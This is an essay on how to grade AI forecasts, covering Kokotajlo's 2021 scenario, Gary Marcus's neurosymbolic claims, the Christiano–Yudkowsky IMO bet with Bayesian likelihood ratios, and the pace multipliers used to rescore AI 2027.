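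### A count of 35 predictions

A reader graded the essay in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (February 2025). Each statement about 2022 to 2024 that could pass as a meaningful prediction got 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong.

| Grade | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
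| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All items | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column is the sum of the yearly figures. The grader instead reports totals of 8 for partly right and 6 for wrong, which looks like an addition error. The grader also reports an average of 1.43 points, but the yearly figures give 1.34.

By this count, Kokotajlo was entirely right on 54% of the items, with the share falling from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. That is a good result for a story that he didn't offer as a list of predictions. The grader found that Kokotajlo did better on technical matters than on social ones and, if anything, underestimated AI systems. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 on the same scale, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average, so other forecasts from 2021 would make a fairer comparison.

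The grader spent about an hour on the scores, relying mostly on intuition, and other people judged some of the items differently. For example, the grader lists the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive. Collier told Kokotajlo that developers had trained some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed. Another prediction was that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10^25 operations. The grader compared this with a model that used a fourteenth as many, until a commenter suggested Grok-2, which used 3 × 10^25.

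A single score also doesn't show whether the causal reasoning behind a prediction was right. Kokotajlo wrote that the chip shortage would ease in 2024, "not because demand has slackened" but because the industry had had time to build new factories. The grader picked this as one of the worst predictions. Demand hadn't slackened, and companies were building factories, but Collier notes that nearly all of the factories were late. Only seven opened between 2022 and 2024, by the grader's count, and none could make the most advanced chips. Kokotajlo was right about demand and about how the industry would respond, but wrong about how quickly. Someone trying to improve his model would need to know this and couldn't learn it from a score of zero.

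The count also stops before the essay's best-known mistake about a cause, its prediction for 2025 and 2026 that training on games would lead to useful assistants. Extending the count to those years would not help much, because if "useful assistants" earned 2 points and "trained on games" earned 0, the average would be 1, the same as for two near misses.

### Marcus and the wall

Sceptics also describe mechanisms. In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the case against relying on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, in his Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that these networks work by finding similarities to examples they have seen, so they fail in unfamiliar situations. Symbolic programs instead follow explicit rules that apply to any case, just as the equation x = y + 2 gives the right x for every y.

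Marcus's best evidence was a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time so that players can't memorise it. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by about three to one. He also cited research in which larger language models improved less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense than on other measures. He concluded that developers were "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns" from scaling up models and their training data. He recommended neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbols.

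Marcus gave no dates or probabilities, and his claims about scaling and about hybrids need separate grades. His suggestion that returns were already diminishing now looks wrong. GPT-4 came out a year later, used a much bigger training run than GPT-3, and was a large advance. Marcus had hedged with "perhaps", but a reader who believed his warning in 2022 would have expected much less from the next generation of models.

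Marcus (2026) now describes the essay differently. He wrote on X that it was not about AI's "potential upper limits" but argued that scaling language models alone would not reach AGI and that developers would have to add symbolic tools. This fairly summarizes the essay's main argument but leaves out the passage on diminishing returns, a phrase he took credit for in an interview with Communications of the ACM.

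Nobody can grade the claim about AGI yet, because developers have added so many other methods since 2022 that they never fully tested scaling alone. They may have added those methods because scaling was failing or because the methods were cheaper.

The claim about hybrids is more interesting, because developers did surround their models with ordinary software, which engineers call a harness. The harness carries out the model's requests, such as running a program or opening a file, and controls what information the model receives. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Marcus wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*: "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He pointed to a central file with 486 branching conditions, written in a style that the founders of symbolic AI would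 have recognised.

The amount of code can't establish that. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) cites an estimate that 98.4% of the published code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs an instruction and the program carries it out. But the model's abilities are in its billions of adjustable values, which that code doesn't include.

A better test is to keep the model fixed and change the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation does this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that are new to the models. It scores each model once with the same minimal harness used for every model, and once with a harness adapted to the memory features its developer designed. Infobae reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79.3% with the minimal harness and 97.7% with the adapted one, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% and 99.1%. The adapted harness therefore raised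 Claude's score by about 18 points and Gemini's by about 35.

On the minimal harness alone, however, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November. So better models account for most of the progress on this test, and Marcus's "isn't better because of scaling" looks too strong. The result doesn't show that scaling caused the improvement either, since developers changed how they trained the models as well as their size.

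Symbolic rules seem to matter most where a system must never break a rule. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model to answer in an exact format, which it did 93% of the time. Adding a rule in ordinary code raised this to 100%. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says his team deletes unnecessary instructions and code with each new model. Apart from the visual interface, most of what remains handles safety, permissions and automatic checks. If this harness of instructions and code shrinks as models improve, it probably isn't the main source of their ability.

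Marcus repeated his claim in an interview published on 7 November 2026, which Infobae quotes in Spanish. "Now everyone does it, but nobody wants to admit it," he said of adding traditional programming (translated). Infobae disputes that nobody admits it, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published articles about harness engineering, and Amazon and Google DeepMind openly use the word "neurosymbolic". Marcus also calls the present additions "patches" and thinks developers need to start again from scratch. This is consistent with his comment in the spring that Claude Code was only a first step, but it makes today's products weak evidence for the kind of hybrid he most wants.

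### How finely to describe a cause

Whether Kokotajlo was right about the cause depends on how much detail the description includes.

| How developers would produce useful assistants | Verdict |
|---|---|
| With neural networks | Right, but hardly anyone in AI would have denied it |
| By training language models through trial and reward | Right |
| By training them on games | Wrong |
| By training them on Diplomacy, against human players | Wrong |

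The first description is too general to earn any credit. The last is too specific, because Kokotajlo's story would have been much the same with a different negotiation game. A useful description is specific enough that some informed person at the time would have bet against it. Further detail should count only if the forecaster would have expected something different without it.

By that standard, the description should include games. Kokotajlo expected companions that play video games because he expected developers to train on games. If he had expected them to train on programming, he would have had reason to predict that programming assistants would come first. The second row therefore counts in his favor and the third against him. How much credit he deserves for the second row depends on how obvious it was in 2021.

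Marcus's mechanism has the opposite problem, since almost any system would confirm it. He counts any call to ordinary computer code as symbolic AI. A sympathetic reader of his post on Claude Code pointed out that OpenAI was already checking GPT-3's output for forbidden content by matching strings of text. By Marcus's definition, GPT-3 was therefore a hybrid too, yet in 2022 he had used it as an example of what goes wrong without symbols. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) acknowledge that neuro-symbolic AI is a "broad church".

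He was already using this broad definition in 2022, when he described nearly all software as symbol manipulation and counted the Go program AlphaGo as a hybrid because it combined a neural network with a symbolic search through possible moves. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) likewise lists computer code among the symbolic tools he considers indispensable. But the definition is too broad to distinguish his forecast from that of anyone who expected companies to write software around their models.

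A narrower version of the prediction is that symbolic code does the part of a task that the network does badly, as when a language model writes a short program to do arithmetic. That has happened, and it was a real prediction, because prominent researchers rejected it. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, has said that adding a symbolic, hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake", according to Scientific American. Marcus says the next step must be a still narrower version, in which developers build explicit knowledge and models of the world into their systems.

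"Scaling" is just as loosely defined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in 2017 that computing power, data and the length of training matter much more than clever new methods. By that description, training a model longer on coding problems is scaling, so Claude Code can confirm both Amodei's mechanism and Marcus's, even though Marcus presents them as rivals.

### Grading the steps

A forecaster could avoid much of this argument by writing down the causal steps in advance, so others can grade each one. Here are the steps that lead to assistants in Kokotajlo's essay, with the grades they might receive now.

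| Step | Grade |
|---|---|
| Developers train very large models on text and images | Right |
| They build systems that work for longer before answering | Right |
| They train these systems by trial and reward to act as agents | Right in outline |
| They use games for this training, starting with Diplomacy | Wrong |
| An AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025 | Three years early, by another method |
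| Skills learned on games carry over to paid work | Untested |
| Useful assistants arrive in 2026 | Right |

The sixth step is untested because developers trained agents directly on tasks that resemble paid work and didn't need to find out whether game skills carry over. The arrival of the assistants therefore isn't evidence that game skills carry over. A grader who checked only the last row would miss this and might trust the next forecast that depends on such a transfer.

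This table is only an illustration, because I chose the steps when the outcome was known.

A forecaster would have to list the steps beforehand, give each one a probability and a way to check it, and say which ones the conclusion depends on. Kokotajlo later described the trends behind his essay as a skeleton and the story as "flesh on those bones". If he had said in 2021 whether the games belonged to the trends or to the story, readers would now know how seriously to take the mistake.

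Forecasters should also give separate probabilities for the event and for the route to it. Suppose two people in 2021 both gave useful assistants a 60% chance of arriving by 2026, but one gave a 15% chance that they would arrive through training on games and the other gave 50%. Both have a Brier score of 0.16 for the event, but for the route the first scores 0.02 and the second 0.25. The gap between the two probabilities also shows how much a forecast depends on one route. The first forecaster expected assistants to arrive even if training on games turned out to be useless.

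Marcus could use the same method by naming a test, predicting how far the best model's score will fall when someone removes a particular kind of symbolic code, and giving a date. ARC Prize's two harnesses already provide a rough version of that experiment. A believer in scaling could also forecast the drop, and if the two forecasts differed, the result would count against one of them.

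## How much a correct prediction supports the model behind it

When two forecasters disagree and events prove one of them right, how much that should change anyone's mind depends on how far apart their forecasts were. Suppose A and B are rival models of AI progress, and E is an event that has since happened. By Bayes' theorem,

P(A | E) = P(A) · P(E | A) / P(E)

P(B | E) = P(B) · P(E | B) / P(E)

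P(A) is the probability that A is right, judged before the event, and P(E | A) is how probable the event would be if A were right. Dividing one line by the other cancels P(E):

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

To update the odds between models A and B after an event, multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the event's probability under A divided by its probability under B. If the event had a 90% chance under A and a 30% chance under B, the ratio is 3, and someone who started at even odds should now think A three times as likely as B. If it had a 90% chance under both, the odds don't change, however impressive the forecast looks. The benchmark results of 2025 were close to this second case, since Epoch AI found that people with short and long timelines had forecast them about equally well.

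### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a question about AI progress that they would answer differently. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, with heavy investment and large economic effects before any transformation. Yudkowsky thought sudden advances were more likely and the future was harder to predict. Most of their disagreements would take decades to settle. For example, Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view made it more likely that somebody would spend $10 trillion on training a single model.

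Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level by 2025 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly six-problem contest for school students. Christiano first put the chance at about 1% for 2024, then at under 4% by the end of 2025. He raised his figure to 8% after going through ten past contests and noticing how often four solved problems had been enough for gold. Yudkowsky, who spent less time on it, said at least 16%. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano published in February 2022, gives the terms as under 8% against over 16%. Soon afterwards, he began treating Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%.

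In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Each company's system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold. According to the announcement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, OpenAI's model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* adds that OpenAI claimed to have used only general-purpose techniques.

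Christiano had promised on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to concede if someone credibly announced that an AI built before 15 July had fully solved enough problems. The market resolved to yes, with his confirmation.

The likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08, or 2. Someone who had given the two men's views equal weight should now favour Yudkowsky's by 2 to 1, or about 67:33. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84 in Christiano's favour, which would have moved even odds only to about 52:48. Christiano expressed this in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit, and Christiano about an eighth of a bit.

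Even 67:33 may be too large a change. If Christiano had kept his earlier estimate of 4%, the ratio would have been 4 and the new odds 80:20. He raised his estimate after looking through some old exam papers, which halved the ratio. He admitted that the bet compared two people who had each thought for a few hours, which is poor evidence about their underlying models, and that it would be reasonable not to update much. One reader suggested multiplying the odds by about 1.05 instead of 2.

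The outcome also supported views other than Yudkowsky's. One commenter had given 30%, which they called "just an intuition". That is 1.9 times Yudkowsky's 16%, so the outcome favored the commenter's intuition over Yudkowsky's model almost as strongly as it favored his model over Christiano's. Another commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have given more than 16%. On Metaculus, however, forecasters gave about 8% to a stricter version of the challenge, so Christiano's estimate was not unusual.

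### Fast progress and abrupt progress

Christiano wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. His probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump to AI far beyond human ability, would rise from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 2.3 and 2, so he was treating the medal as about twice as likely in worlds where each outcome happens as in worlds where it doesn't.

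He also listed limits on what the bet could show. There was no trend in IMO scores to extrapolate, so the result couldn't discredit extrapolation. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so a sudden advance there would not show that progress is sudden in crowded fields. He said he would update less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems.

According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rated five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad easy or medium, and the sixth was "brutal". The exam usually has two hard problems. The AI systems solved the five and failed the sixth, which Epoch AI considers a gain in reliability and no sign of a new ability.

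The approach to gold was also fairly gradual. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* pointed out before the contest that Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024. The medal came much sooner than Christiano expected in 2021, but progress over the last year or so before it looked gradual, as he thought progress usually does. OpenAI placed the result in a series of tests that take top humans 0.1, 1, 10 and then 100 minutes per problem. That series is weaker evidence of gradual progress, because OpenAI picked the tests after its models had done well on them.

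Asking how an AI would win gold might have distinguished the two views better than asking when. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano said that if an AI did win gold, he would give it only a 20% chance of solving all six problems, and guessed that Yudkowsky might say 50%. If Yudkowsky had accepted that figure, Christiano would have given the failure on the sixth problem a probability of 80% and Yudkowsky 50%, a ratio of 1.6 in Christiano's favour. The medal itself favoured Yudkowsky by a ratio of 2, so the two results together would have favoured him by only 1.25, or about 56:44. The extra question could therefore have removed most of his advantage.

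### Ten successes with one cause

Christiano said he would have liked a bigger portfolio of bets. If ten bets each had a likelihood ratio of 2, and their results were independent under each model, the ratios would multiply to give odds of about a thousand to one. But results in AI often aren't independent, because they share a cause.

Suppose model A gives reinforcement learning a 60% chance of working well on language models, model B gives it 30%, and the models agree about everything else. If the technique works, each of ten benchmark scores has a 90% chance of jumping, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. A jump on any one benchmark then has a probability of 58% under A and 34% under B, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio for all ten jumps together is 2, not the figure of over 200 that comes from multiplying the ten separate ratios. Once a few scores have jumped, both models imply that the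 technique works and that the rest will probably follow, and A gave the technique only twice the chance of working that B did.

Coding scores, mathematics scores and time horizons all rose quickly in 2024 and 2025, and reinforcement learning may account for much of the rise in each. Correctly predicting all three may therefore support a forecaster's model little more than predicting one. Correct predictions about chip prices or public opinion as well would be better evidence for the model, because those depend on other causes.

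Yudkowsky's 16% had only one trial, because nobody can rerun the years from 2021 to 2025. By contrast, a weather forecaster who says 16% on a hundred different days can check whether it rained on about sixteen of them. Christiano calculated in the exchange that if he gave eight unlikely events 4% each, Yudkowsky gave them 12% each, and none happened, the odds would shift by a factor of 2 in Christiano's favour. He would therefore need eight bets to get as much evidence as Yudkowsky got from one gold medal, even assuming that the eight events are independent.

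### Models that could have fitted other pasts

A model should get credit only for the probability it gave an outcome beforehand. A model with adjustable settings can easily get too much credit, because someone can choose the settings that match what happened. Suppose a rigid model gave the observed result a 50% chance. A flexible model has ten equally plausible settings, one of which gave the result an 80% chance while the others gave it almost no chance. The flexible model fits better than the rigid one with that one setting, but its average over all ten is only 8%, so the evidence favours the rigid model by a factor of about six.

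*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* starts from the 20-minute horizon of OpenAI's o3 at 80% reliability. It allows for nine months of progress, three since o3's release and six for the delay between a company's internal models and its public ones. It also shortens the doubling time from four months to three because mathematics is easy to check. That gives three doublings and a horizon of 160 minutes, well above the 90 minutes that contestants have per problem. A four-month doubling time gives 95 minutes, which is only just enough, and METR's long-run doubling time of seven months gives 49, which is too short. A reader objected to the word "predictable" and suspected "post facto wiggling". The adjustments may all be sensible, but the writer made them after the result.

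The best-known dispute about flexibility concerns the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The forecasters used it to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company can, much faster and more cheaply. They gave a 45% probability to time horizons growing faster than exponentially, with each doubling quicker than the last, even before AI systems help with AI research. In June 2025, a critic who writes as titotal argued at length that this had no empirical support, that the choice of curve was arbitrary, and that other curves through the same few data points lead to very different dates. The forecasters had also replaced a fitted date for one benchmark with their own judgement.

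If a forecast assumes accelerating progress, the date it gives depends surprisingly little on what AI can do today, because the assumed acceleration largely determines that date. To illustrate with round numbers rather than the forecasters' own settings, if the first doubling of AI's time horizon takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 50 months in total. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, AI reaches a working month of 167 hours after 31 months. Starting from one second, it gets there only 12 months later. With steady five-month doublings, the same change in starting horizon would delay the date by 49 months.

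One way to check the curve is to run it backwards. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon in February 2025, the same settings place GPT-2's two-second horizon in 2016, about three years before GPT-2 came out. A forecaster could fix this by shortening the first doubling time to 3.4 months. The curve would then fit both points, and the horizon would become infinite in under three years instead of just over four. This fit is weak support for the new curve, because the forecaster chose the doubling time to match past data and could have matched different data just as easily.

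Eli Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted several of the corrections, paid titotal a $500 bounty and agreed that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary. But he called the model the "least bad" one available, and thought that forecasters have to estimate important influences even without data, because leaving them out is also a guess. A critic in the same discussion suspected that the forecasters had tuned the settings to support what they already believed. Lifland said he had tried not to but probably had to some extent, and conceded that having so many free settings was a reason for distrust. He also said the modelling had changed his and Kokotajlo's forecast dates.

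Both sides are partly right, because they were mostly arguing about different things. Someone who has to plan for 2027 needs a probability, and a model built on guesses may supply a better one than a trend line alone. That is a reason to use the least bad model available, but being the least bad is not evidence that the model is true.

Events can still support the model, as long as readers judge it by the probabilities in a dated edition. Lifland said that his updated versions gave superhuman coders a 25% to 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and that someone who ruled out the built-in acceleration but accepted the rest would still get more than 10%. If such coders arrive by then, the evidence will favour the versions with acceleration over the version without it by a factor of less than four. The date of the edition matters because the forecasters keep revising their estimates. FutureSearch,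 which contributed a more conservative forecast to the original, shows in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved later during 2025 and earlier again at the start of 2026.

### Anthropic's forecast, broken into steps

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science and technology office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this partly as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make the forecast testable. He decided it would clearly be false if AI obviously could not automate AI research, or do most remote office work, by the start of July 2027. He gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance and assumed Anthropic meant about 50%. On those figures,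 the arrival of powerful AI by then would favour Anthropic's view over Greenblatt's by a factor of about eight, and its absence would favour Greenblatt's by a factor of nearly two.

Waiting until 2027 for the answer would leave no time to act on it. Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025 offered an earlier test. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* found that this was true of a minority of teams at Anthropic, but that the figure for the whole company was nearer 50%. The prediction was a poor test in any case, because Anthropic's employees reported that AI was speeding them up by only 20% to 40% even though it was already writing perhaps half of their code.

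Greenblatt therefore worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. He took the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, compressed it into about 60% of the time, and wrote down what should happen along the way.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | About an hour and a half |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
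| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | |

His own forecast was much slower. He expected a speed-up of 1.75 times and nearly day-long tasks by the end of 2026, roughly where the fast timeline stood in March. He used METR's trend to forecast year-end horizons of 16 hours at 50% reliability and three hours at 80%.

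Progress in the spring of 2026 was closer to the fast timeline than he had expected. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April, he put the speed-up for research engineering at about 1.75 times. He had little confidence in that number, but it matched his forecast for December eight months early and was only a month behind the fast timeline. In METR's measurements, the Mythos preview had also reached his year-end figure for the 80% horizon by May. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, described the best systems as often completing tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours.

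By the summer, progress seems to have fallen behind the fast timeline, which required engineers to be almost three times as fast in June and five times as fast in September. In August, AI Futures Project reported Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold speed-up for coding and Greenblatt's of 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole. In the comments on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt had said that the fast timeline required horizons to double in less than a month, while he expected doubling to take about five and a half months. Wiblin puts the recent doubling time at four months, much closer to what Greenblatt expected.

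This verdict depends on how much AI speeds people up, which nobody has measured well. In Anthropic's internal survey, employees reported a fourfold gain in productivity, enough to put the company ahead of the June milestone. Greenblatt doubted that the survey measured the relevant speedup. An employee might say "four times" because last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, even though some of those tasks were hardly worth doing. If Anthropic had instead gained as much from AI as it would from having all its staff work four times as fast, Greenblatt wrote, he would cut his median for fully automated coding from four years away to 1.3.

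He also estimated how much each figure would speed up AI progress. His rough formula assumes that a labour speed-up of s makes research on algorithms s^0.55 times as fast, and that algorithms account for two-thirds of progress. A fourfold speed-up would then make AI progress about 75% faster, while his own April estimate of a 1.55-fold speed-up for all labour would make it about 18% faster.

The amount of code engineers produce doesn't establish how much AI has raised their productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain. METR (2026) showed that very different situations could produce the same eightfold rise. AI might make coding at least 23 times faster while researchers spend the time they save on other bottlenecks,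 which would make them 2.75 times as productive overall. Or AI might speed up coding much less, but extra code might be so valuable that researchers spend nearly all their time producing it.

METR's time-horizon measure could confirm the milestone on which the two timelines were only nine months apart, but not the later ones, where they differ much more. Greenblatt guessed that horizons on a company's own engineering tasks are about half of METR's, so the day-long tasks due in March would correspond to a METR horizon of 16 hours. The two-week tasks due in June would correspond to about 160 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure.

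Even a long horizon would not establish the rest of Anthropic's forecast. Wiblin cites a METR rule of thumb that a system always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Full automation requires AI to do the last third too, which Greenblatt expected to take a lot of extra work. Greenblatt also reconstructed the milestones himself, and Anthropic never endorsed them. He assumed fairly smooth progress, so someone who expects a sudden breakthrough in early 2027 could accept every missed milestone in 2026 without giving up the forecast.

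Greenblatt said beforehand how he would update his forecast, which limits his room to reinterpret the results. If the fast timeline had held through June, he would have raised his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%, which implies a likelihood ratio of only about 2.8. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than that timeline, he planned to move his own dates earlier and thought Anthropic should probably move its dates later. Progress in 2026 looked like this second case by August.

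## Grading whole scenarios such as AI 2027

Greenblatt could take his milestones from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) because the scenario gives dates, and often numbers, for its events. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. Its systems take over coding, then advance during 2027 to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

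### The cost of detail

A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* is almost certainly false as a whole. Suppose a scenario contains thirty independent events, each with a 90% chance of happening. About 27 of them should happen, but all thirty will happen only 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). The events in *AI 2027* depend on one another, so the exact odds differ, but the conclusion still holds, and its two endings can't both occur. Lifland described a trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thought it valuable to work out specific possibilities in detail even if each one is unlikely.

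A grader can count how many of the scenario's events happened and measure how late they were. Grading the whole scenario as true or false would be pointless, since any equally detailed rival would be false too.

Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come after 2029. A scenario set in the most likely year will usually run ahead of events if the median is later.

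Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030, for example, while the scenario's pace implies one in March 2027. The scenario was published in April 2025, so a superhuman coder arrives after 23 months in the scenario and after about five years in his forecast. If he assumed a constant pace, he should have expected events to move at roughly 40% of the scenario's speed.

### From a story to a multiplier

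The AI Futures Project's method is to write a detailed scenario such as AI 2027, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecasters estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, then speed up or slow down the rest of their forecast to match.

The comparison produces a pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A value of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. For a single item, a grader can calculate it as

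m = (time the story took to reach the observed level) / (time that actually passed)

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out and $500 billion six months later, in October 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion by June 2025. The rise took two or three months in the scenario and six in reality, so m is between a third and a half.

Dividing times rather than increases matters when a quantity grows exponentially. If a scenario predicts eightfold growth in a year and the quantity grows only fourfold, it has completed two of the three predicted doublings, so m is 0.67. Dividing the actual increase by the predicted increase would give 3/7, or 0.43.

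To rescale the remaining dates, the forecaster divides the time from publication by m:

new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) / m

The scenario's "takeoff", its advance from automated coding to superintelligence, runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. With m at 0.65, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from December 2027 to mid-2029. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives the same range.

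The formula assumes that events are following the scenario's path. If they have taken an entirely different path, the multiplier is meaningless, and whether they have is a matter of judgement.

### The February 2026 grading

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. Averaging predictions within each category and then combining the categories gave 58% to 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

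The results differ because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computation, which had grown mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged 0.95, for example, the other eight must have averaged about 0.58 to produce a mean of 0.75. The forecasters preferred the category averages because most of their uncertainty is about how capable a given amount of computation will make AI, and they can measure capability more directly. This choice is reasonable but affects the forecast substantially.

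| Way of averaging | Multiplier | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest figure | 0.58 | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| Overall estimate | 0.65 | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of single predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of single predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The forecasters thought even the 65% dates were probably too early, because they expected training computation and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future. When they allowed for this slowdown in their newer model, the predicted takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

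One of the worst results was for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, which is 19% of the predicted gain. By late November, Claude Opus 4.5 had raised the best score to 80.9%, or 68% of the predicted gain. If the deadline was the end of August and the predicted score rose in a straight line, the multiplier for this item was 0.19 at the deadline and 0.44 three months later. Benchmark scores jump when companies release new models, so the multiplier for any one benchmark depends heavily on when it is calculated.

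Revenue did better. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.

The forecasters also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on schedule. Companies did advertise agents as personal assistants that could order food or book a trip, and few people used them. Coding agents were more successful. The forecasters estimated that the leading company was two months or less ahead of its rivals, whereas OpenBrain leads by three to nine months in the story. They admitted that some of the correct statements, such as those about training a model to follow a written specification, were already true when they published.

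*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, was more generous. It found that essentially everything the scenario had set for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. Five months of the scenario had therefore taken six months in reality, which gives a multiplier of about 0.83. Descriptive predictions are easier to satisfy than numerical ones because a grader can accept a rough match. For example, a reader of the February grading complained that the scenario had never specified how often "frequently updated" models would receive updates.

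### When the yardstick moves

The multiplier also depends on which version of the forecast is used as the baseline. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon for coding was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model, which is the right comparison for grading the model. It was moving at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in their originally published graph, which contained an error but is the right comparison for grading what readers saw in April 2025.

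The forecasters had also revised their starting value for the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI makes the development of better algorithms. Progress on this measure looked slow mainly because they had lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

For example, suppose the forecasters estimated the speed-up at 1.1 at the start of the year and predicted 1.3 by the end. They now believe it was 1.0 at the start and 1.1 at the end. Measured from their original starting value, there was no progress, so the multiplier is zero. Measured from the corrected value, the speed-up rose by half the predicted amount, so the multiplier is 0.5. A multiplier of zero correctly shows how far behind schedule the world is, but it is a bad guide to how fast the speed-up is growing. AI Futures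 Project acknowledged in August that "pace" suits this item less well than the others.

The speed-up from AI tools is also the item with the weakest data. METR's randomised trial found that early-2025 AI tools slowed open-source developers down. In a later survey, in a different setting, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up for coding. A reader of the February grading thought such subjective estimates might be far off in either direction, and noted that individual reports at Anthropic ranged from 30% to 700%.

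By August 2026 the forecasters put the overall pace at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's. They had changed what they counted since February, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. They dropped the late-2025 predictions about computation and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which removed the poor SWE-bench result. They also split the research speed-up into one estimate for public systems and another for companies' internal ones.

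The scenario's biggest quantitative error by then was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the forecasters used, though they wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey. Public attention has little direct effect on how fast AI improves, so this error gives no obvious reason to forecast a later date for superintelligence.

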